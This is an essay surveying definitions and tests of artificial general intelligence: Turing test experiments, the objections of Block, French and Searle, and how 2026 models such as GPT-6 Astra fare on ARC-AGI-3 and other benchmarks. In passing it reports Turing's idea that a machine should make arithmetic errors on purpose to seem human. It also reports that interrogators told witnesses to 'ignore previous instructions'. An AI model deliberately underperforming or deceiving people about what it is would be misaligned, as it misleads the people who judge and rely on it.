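Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 1/2 before any tosses and 151/227, or about 67 per cent, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A predictor that treats all sequences as equally likely would still give 50 per cent, even after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule does much better with biased coins and hardly any worse with fair ones.

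Some methods are more general than others in an orderly world. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias, but if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, it settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person notices the pattern. Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison between animals, arguing that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon because human intelligence solves a much broader range of problems.

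Yudkowsky's reply also answers an argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many tasks. Different tasks can share a solution. For example, Laplace's rule can be used to predict flips of a coin with any bias. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the theorem assumes problems are evenly distributed, which isn't true of the tasks that matter in our universe. He still thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but the theorem doesn't prove that claim about people.

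### Proposals to drop the term

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until we specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and a system succeeds at everything except one kind of task, which it always fails. The system just passes if that kind makes up 10 per cent of the tasks, but falls short if it makes up 10.1 per cent.

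This would happen with any pass mark, including the one in a driving test, and it doesn't mean the system's abilities are fragile. But Majumdar is right that many disputes about AGI are about the choice of tasks. He also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. As with the impossibility of deciding whether every program will stop, we can still test a particular system and gather good evidence about it.

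In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning, and that its definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people who claim to be building it. They say that promises of AGI help technology companies attract public money, avoid accountability and resist regulation. The $100 billion test is good evidence for part of this charge, because it defined AGI by what investors were due. The charge fits some other definitions badly, such as Legg and Hutter's, which came out three years before Legg co-founded DeepMind. Their definition relies on a score that is impossible to calculate, so no one could use it to show investors that AGI had arrived. Even if companies use the term for their own ends, a machine may still come to match human abilities.

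Todd thinks the term AGI is still useful for warning people about what may be coming, but he would rather people named the specific ability they mean, such as automating AI research or doing most work that people can do remotely. He also discusses "transformative AI", Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A machine that was very good at scientific research but useless at most other jobs might be transformative, but it would not meet a definition of AGI that requires breadth.

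## Would a machine that passes for human be generally intelligent?

Turing wanted to judge machines without first defining intelligence. He thought that answering "Can machines think?" from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers use now, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

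The interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about 30 seconds gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing expected a good machine to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. That figure was a separate prediction, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

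Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail his test, because it might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought this didn't matter if some machine could pass. So he treated passing, but not failing, as good evidence of whether a machine is intelligent.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

Jones and Bergen (2025), cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a machine had passed. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online. In each game, an interrogator held two typed conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and then chose which was human. Interrogators who can't tell the difference should judge the machine to be the human about half the time.

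The systems were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games they also gave it a persona, telling it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators took the machine for the human this often:

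| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. Strictly speaking, people could therefore tell it apart from a human, since an interrogator who always chose the less human-seeming witness would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Without the persona, it did much worse. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

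Because five minutes is short, the published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds an experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for AGI, but for the imitation game it offers only evidence from earlier GPT models.

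Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by asking a machine to imitate a particular person. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages, and the researcher's friends and colleagues acted as interrogators. They correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to rule out guessing. The rules also helped the system by banning questions that would have revealed which was the machine, such as what the interrogator had last given the researcher as a birthday present.

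### Is passing too easy?

The interrogators in San Diego were not very demanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. The most successful interrogators said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this.

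In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked 33 AI experts to judge whether captions, word associations and conversations came from humans or from machines, mostly older models. The experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Nobody has yet repeated the San Diego test with expert interrogators, or run it for an hour or more.

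A machine can be better than people at telling machine writing from human writing. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. In their experiments, more than 3,800 people saw a human answer beside one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. People asked to pick the human answer over GPT-5's did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5 did far better as the judge. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93 per cent accuracy. The answers differed in ways most people missed, so passing as human does not prove that a machine's behaviour matches a person's. But punctuation has little to do with intelligence, so a machine that fails because of its punctuation might still be as capable as a person.

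Another worry is that a machine might perform flawlessly without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He imagined programmers who write down every possible conversation of a certain length in which one side sounds like a sensible person. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine would pass, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because its programmers had thought of every reply.

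Nobody could build this machine. If the judge sends only four messages, each of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible sequences, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be only logically possible, to show that behaviour alone doesn't define intelligence. But storing that many replies is physically impossible, so no real machine passes this way. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, far too few to store a reply to every conversation, so it has to work out its replies. By Block's principle, researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it does so intelligently.

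### Is passing too hard?

The psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that a machine able to pass his test would be intelligent. But in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), he argued that a skilled interrogator could catch any machine that had not lived a human life. She would first ask a sample of people odd questions, such as how well the name "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good a pen would be as a weapon. People answer such questions using the many associations they have built up over a lifetime and are mostly unaware of. She would then ask the machine and the human in the test the same questions, and see whose answers were closer to those of her sample.

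French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added that these questions could reveal physical differences between a machine and a person. He called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence, since only a near copy of a human could pass.

French may have underestimated how much a machine can learn from text. People write about teddy bears, film stars and improvised weapons, so a language model can pick up many of the associations without a body. Zhang and colleagues asked people and language models for the word they associated with a cue word, and showed the answers to judges. The judges correctly classified 58 per cent of the human answers and 47 per cent of the machine ones, so on average they did barely better than chance. But a simple classifier did much better, so the associations still differed. French's interrogator would be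 closer to the classifier, because she compares the answers with survey results instead of relying on her impressions. The San Diego interrogators didn't make this comparison, so the models' success there doesn't refute French.

### Copying a person and equalling one

French illustrated his point with an island where seagulls are the only flying things anybody knows. The island's philosophers decide that a machine can fly only if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Helicopters and jets would fail this test. Even if the islanders are right that only a far more advanced civilisation could build something that passes, it doesn't follow that they couldn't build a machine that flies.

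The same mistake is easy to make about artificial minds. General intelligence doesn't require perfect imitation of a person. An intelligent alien could learn our mathematics and our trades and still have no idea why "Flugly" is a bad name for a film star. Imitating a person so well that no interrogator could ever detect it might require reproducing the effects of a human body, a childhood and a culture, perhaps by copying a brain in great detail, and that may well be beyond us. So the threshold claim could be true of perfect imitation but false of AGI.

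A machine that could imitate a person perfectly would be generally intelligent, at least in everything people can do by typing, because an interrogator could teach it an unfamiliar game and see whether it learned as well as a person. Passing for human during five or fifteen minutes of small talk is a much weaker test.

Experiments support the distinction. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona and told to use slang, the share of interrogators who took it for human rose from 36 to 73 per cent. Its weights were the same, so the instructions changed how human it seemed far more than how intelligent it was. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of image captions, a model called GIT wrote more accurate captions than one called BLIP, but judges found BLIP's harder to tell from human ones. Jones and Bergen now think the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine is. In *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, French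 (2012) proposed giving up imitation as a goal and building computers that interact with people.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle objected that no behaviour, however general, would be enough. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) was a response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. A program might correctly answer that he didn't eat it, although that isn't in the story. Some researchers took such answers to show that the program understood the story.

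Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him pages of characters. He identifies each character by its shape, follows the rules and passes other characters back. He doesn't know that the pages contain stories and questions, but the rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would still not understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program can't be enough to produce understanding, because a computer running a program also only follows rules for handling symbols.

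He was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. Neither term describes a level of ability. A machine that did every job as well as a person could satisfy most of the definitions of AGI even if strong AI were false.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. The whole system might understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as a brain understands things that no single neuron does. Searle replied that if he memorised all the rules and did the work in his head, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

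That reply is less decisive than it sounds. If the systems reply is right, a man who carried out the whole program in his head would support a second process of understanding that he had no access to, so his report that he doesn't understand Chinese would be evidence only about himself. The scale of the computation also makes our intuitions about the room hard to trust. Llama 3.1 performs roughly 810 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A man who did one every second without rest would take nearly 26,000 years to produce a single token. We can't easily imagine such a process, and our sense that nothing in it understands anything may come from picturing a man with a manual, though this doesn't show that the system does understand.

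Turing had already considered a similar objection in 1950, that a machine can't think unless it feels something. He answered that we could be certain a machine thinks only by being that machine, and that the same is true of other people, yet we assume they think. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they do.

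Searle thought that brains were machines and that a machine built by people could also think if it had the same causal powers. In his view, its makers would need to reproduce whatever in the brain causes understanding, and a program alone would not do that. His argument assumes that the Chinese room answers perfectly, so it sets no limit on what a programmed machine can do. For example, it doesn't rule out a machine finding a valid proof without understanding it.

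### Floridi's "true AI"

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the real thing "true AI", as opposed to Siri or a robot vacuum cleaner. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he wrote that true AI "is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible". He argued that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, mainly because we understand so little about our own brains and intelligence.

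This is the understanding claim. Engineers have since weakened it by producing a wide range of intellectual abilities without having a theory of the brain.

Floridi can reply that his objection was never about abilities. He wrote in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* that a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and less intelligence than a mouse. He describes AI in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* as "successful agency without intelligence". A dishwasher, for example, gets plates clean without knowing what a plate is. The distinction is useful and may be true of today's systems. But a Turing machine is a mathematical description of computing, and a description has no mental life even if the thing it describes does. Floridi needs a further argument to show that a physical computer can't have one.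 If "intelligence" means having a mental life, his claim also leaves open whether a machine could learn and do whatever people can.

### What evidence could change minds

Some of these disagreements could be tested by experiment. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and practice with feedback. If models still passed under those conditions, it would be hard to blame naive judges. If they failed, it would matter how the judges caught them. Unusual punctuation would expose a poor imitation, while failure to learn a simple new task that most people can learn would reveal a gap in the machine's general intelligence. French's claim could also be tested by putting his rating questions to current models and comparing their answers with a survey of people.

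Evidence about how a model produces its answers bears on Block's objection. If researchers found that a model mostly retrieved stored answers, people impressed by its conversation should think less of it, but a model that built up its answers step by step from what it had learned would have little in common with Block's machine.

Conversation with a machine could not change Searle's mind, because his Chinese room already passes every such test. He would need evidence about what causes understanding in brains. If understanding depended only on how the brain processes information, a computer that processed information the same way would understand too, contrary to Searle's view. But if it depended on some chemical or physical property of living tissue, the defenders of strong AI would be wrong. Neuroscientists don't yet know which is true, so people might build a machine that does everything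 a person can do at a keyboard and still not know whether it understands anything.

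## Do the AI systems of 2026 qualify?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He thought people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival, but he left users to decide whether the model qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

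Brockman didn't offer a test for AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI had once expected everyone to agree on when AGI had arrived, but that this hadn't happened. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold. This forecast is about people's opinions, so no result from Astra alone could prove it wrong.

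Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that the 400,000 chips Huang promised in the same post are future revenue for Nvidia. Huang had already declared AGI in March, when Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) observed that nobody could agree on what the term meant. He defined it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. By September nobody had built such a company with an AI model alone, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that his new post didn't mention the definition.

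Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly did, which is a good reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false.

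The AGI Society tried to check it by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. Some of these need a robot. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The society found evidence about Astra for several supposed signs of general intelligence and none for others. It also warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found it, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

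### The Marcus and Brundage test

Marcus already had a test of his own. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short, accurate biographies and obituaries; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
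| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| The most able people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. Both agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

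Failure would be much weaker evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence. The two lower levels contain only six tasks, so a machine has to succeed at two or more of the hardest four to reach eight. Hardly any human could do that, yet people are the standard example of general intelligence.

*Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of his criteria. Later results make that count look low for AI as a whole. By November AI systems had written enormous proofs that computers could check, and one had proved VP ≠ VNP with little human help, a result that might satisfy the discovery task. But the stricter version of the proof-checking task requires a system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without getting any wrong, and nobody has shown that AI can do this. Nobody has shown that it can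 write a great novel or screenplay either, and the judges would have to decide what counts as one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, is closer to the video-game task on Marcus and Brundage's list. It consists of 135 abstract games that the player has never seen. Players are told which actions are available, but not the rules or the goal. In one game, a player has to discover that one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and work out that the goal is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones usually add something new.

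The designers left out anything that depends on language or culture, so that a model could not rely on text it was trained on. They wanted to test whether a player can explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and make a plan.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public to play the games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the AI systems. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. It dropped or revised games that proved too hard.

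Individual players did much worse. ARC Prize published the results of 342 attempts at 25 of the games, and players completed the game in 145, about 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. A machine that solved every game would therefore do better than a typical person.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a system learns. If the median person who completes a level needs h actions and the machine needs a, its score for the level is

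(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives an example in which a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100. The score is the square of that ratio, one tenth, so the machine gets 1 per cent. Squaring makes it almost useless to try actions at random until something works.

Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3:

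| Level | Median person | Machine | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 actions | 40 actions | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 30 actions | 30 actions | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 40 actions | 32 actions | 115% (cut from 156%) | 3 |

The machine's score for the game is (25 + 200 + 345) / 6, or 95 per cent. It explored clumsily on the first level, but what it learned there helped it later.

At first ARC Prize compared machines with the second-best person on each game and capped the score for each level at 100 per cent. It changed both rules because one player's lucky choice could set an unfair standard, and because a single poor level could pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they do not explain the progress that followed.

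The score counts only moves, so a machine can calculate for any length of time between them without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computing power it uses. One of Astra's full runs cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus a small bonus for each one they completed.

### From below 1 per cent to 100

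When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, none of the leading models it tested reached 1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.37 per cent, and Grok 4.20 scored zero.

The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 1 per cent, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 and Opus 4.7 at 0.18. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of games and reasoning to find out why. The models often identified what an action did without working out what it was for. They also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. Completing a level could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required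 it to push shapes into matching places.

Within six months the best models had overcome these problems. The scores below come from the launch results, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
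| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-6 scores 99.95 per cent in the same list, so the November figures are probably comparable with Astra's higher score, not its 62.7 per cent.

Many smaller models still fail ARC-AGI-3 almost completely. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.55 per cent on it, despite scoring 96.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of static puzzles that also tests reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Treating the first benchmark as a measure of general learning ability would have meant badly overestimating the model. People could make the same mistake with a high score on ARC-AGI-3, and discover it only when the next test comes out.

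### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. With it, a model carries only its written notes from one request to the next. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

If a chess player lost her memory after every move and had to rely on her notebook, her results would depend on her note-taking as well as her chess. Similarly, most of what Astra lacked in the standard test was memory of its own earlier thinking. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

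The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players also keep their thoughts between moves.

Some harnesses deserve suspicion because they contain skill supplied by the people who wrote them. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6, using a harness written for a particular game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The adapter contains no knowledge of any game, so this objection doesn't apply to Astra's score of 99.9 per cent.

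In a run with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they began to solve the games.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in March that a real AGI would solve the games because ordinary people can. It doesn't follow that anything that solves them is an AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI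 says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to reason about and adapt to new problems. He doubts there will ever be a single test for something general.

### Weaker results at practical work

Astra's scores on other benchmarks vary much more. The AGI Society lists 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which test how well AI agents carry out practical tasks. A model can therefore solve problems that are beyond nearly all mathematicians and still fail more than half of a set of office-like tasks. The society gives no human scores for these tests, so we can't tell from them how far Astra was behind a person.

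Astra was better than earlier models at using a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

Reliability is often a bigger problem than ability. The evaluator METR gives models software and research tasks, and measures the length of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. In early 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours half the time, a figure it later corrected to about 12 hours. For the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the tasks had to be little more than an hour long.

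The gap between these two figures is surprisingly large. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work and succeeded at half of all 12-hour tasks, it would succeed at 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 3.9 hours (12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). Opus 4.6 fell well short of that, so its failures didn't simply accumulate with the length of the task. It also failed at some fairly short tasks. The longer estimate is less certain, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more.

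Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and newer models can work reliably for longer. But 80 per cent is still a low success rate for many jobs. An assistant who completes each of a job's five steps 80 per cent of the time will finish the job only about a third of the time, unless somebody corrects the mistakes. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours.

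Halperin also looks for signs of AGI in real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, but Astra's release added very little. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields usually fall slightly around the release of major models. These findings suggest that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. They are much weaker evidence on whether Astra is AGI, since investors may be wrong, and a machine could match human abilities for years before it transformed the economy.

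### A verdict for each definition

These results support different answers under different definitions:

| Definition | Best current evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not met |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level: equals the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Far above that level in mathematics, uneven at practical work | Unproven |
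| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks for ten human abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%; newer models are better, but lasting memory is still weak | Very probably not met |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels in new games | Met for these games, unproven for other skills |
| Legg's minimum: does the cognitive things people can typically do | Better than a typical person at new games, doubtful on long projects | Close, but unproven |
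| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Marcus credits Astra with one or two | Not met |
| Turing's imitation game | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed in games of 5 and 15 minutes | Passed, in a short and easy form |
| Legg and Hutter's universal measure | Nobody can calculate the score | None possible |

The answer in Google DeepMind's row was clearer a few months earlier. Before Astra's release, Todd found that models were still worse than almost all humans at simple web navigation, at projects lasting more than a couple of days, and at learning from experience over more than about a week. Models have since become much better at using software, but it is less clear that they have caught up on long projects or learning from experience.

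Memory is the main reason to doubt that any current system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Forrester points out that what Astra learns while playing is lost when the session ends. Brockman told Stratechery that he considers the choice between changing a system's weights and having it write notes a detail, provided the system can learn and adapt to the person using it. He is right that the method doesn't matter, but the notes would have to work as well as a person's memory over months, and no benchmark discussed here tests that.

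### Why people disagree about the same results

Everyone in this dispute agrees that Astra solved the games and that it often fails at practical work. They disagree partly about how to combine the successes with the failures. Suppose a machine beats most people at 95 tasks out of 100 and fails at five that any child can do. Someone who goes by the average will call it more capable than a person, while someone who thinks a general intelligence must have no such gaps will say that it isn't one.

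Walsh belongs to the second group. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. His standard is demanding, but such gaps also count against a system under Legg's minimum, which covers the things people can typically do. A defender of Astra could reply that people have strange gaps too, since most adults can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, as any pocket calculator can, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. That reply is fair only if we stop using people as the measure of general intelligence.

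Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans a system has to be smarter than, at what, and with what tools and memory. Two people may answer these questions differently without noticing. The evidence that AI is "better than a well-educated adult" is usually a list of tasks at which AI does better, although the claim seems to cover the whole range of an adult's abilities.

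*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested this claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on levels of generality, a profile of human abilities or efficient learning did not. Economic definitions couldn't settle the matter without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Astra's results have since strengthened the claim under efficient-learning definitions, at least in games, but the different kinds of definition still lead to different conclusions.

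### Standards that move

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit itself. Forrester, a consultancy, says that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Its main example is Marcus, who helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but answered Huang with his own list, which includes Nobel-quality discoveries. The charge is partly fair, since several tasks on the list are far beyond a well-educated adult. But Marcus and Brundage published the list nearly two years earlier, before the other definition appeared, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra.

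ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice as models mastered the earlier versions, and it is planning another. The tests have become harder, but its definition of AGI has stayed the same. This process could go on forever, so ARC Prize should be able to say what would end it. Its definition implies that the process would end when people could no longer find any skill that humans learn more efficiently than the machine.

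Standards for AGI have also become easier to meet. OpenAI's charter required AGI to outperform humans at most valuable work, but Brockman announced an AGI era without claiming that Astra met that standard. Huang dropped his test of building a billion-dollar company between March and September. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

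Forrester uses a low standard. It wrote in August 2025 that the first stage of AGI would work within a specific domain under close supervision, and it concludes that Astra has reached this stage. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance, but a system that works only in a specific domain is close to what most researchers call narrow AI, so the definition requires little generality.

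Changing the standard can be honest. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so they were right to stop using chess as a test. A change is suspicious when somebody makes it only after seeing the result and can't explain what was wrong with the old standard.

### The claim that AGI had already arrived

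Seven months before Astra, four academics argued in *Nature* that language models had already reached the human level. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) cited GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI-generated scientific hypotheses that experiments had confirmed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the paper's conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

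Chen and colleagues assumed that humans have general intelligence and argued that a fair test can't require more of a machine than of a person. They also argued that sceptics' hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" show a dogmatic commitment to scepticism and are not good scientific theories.

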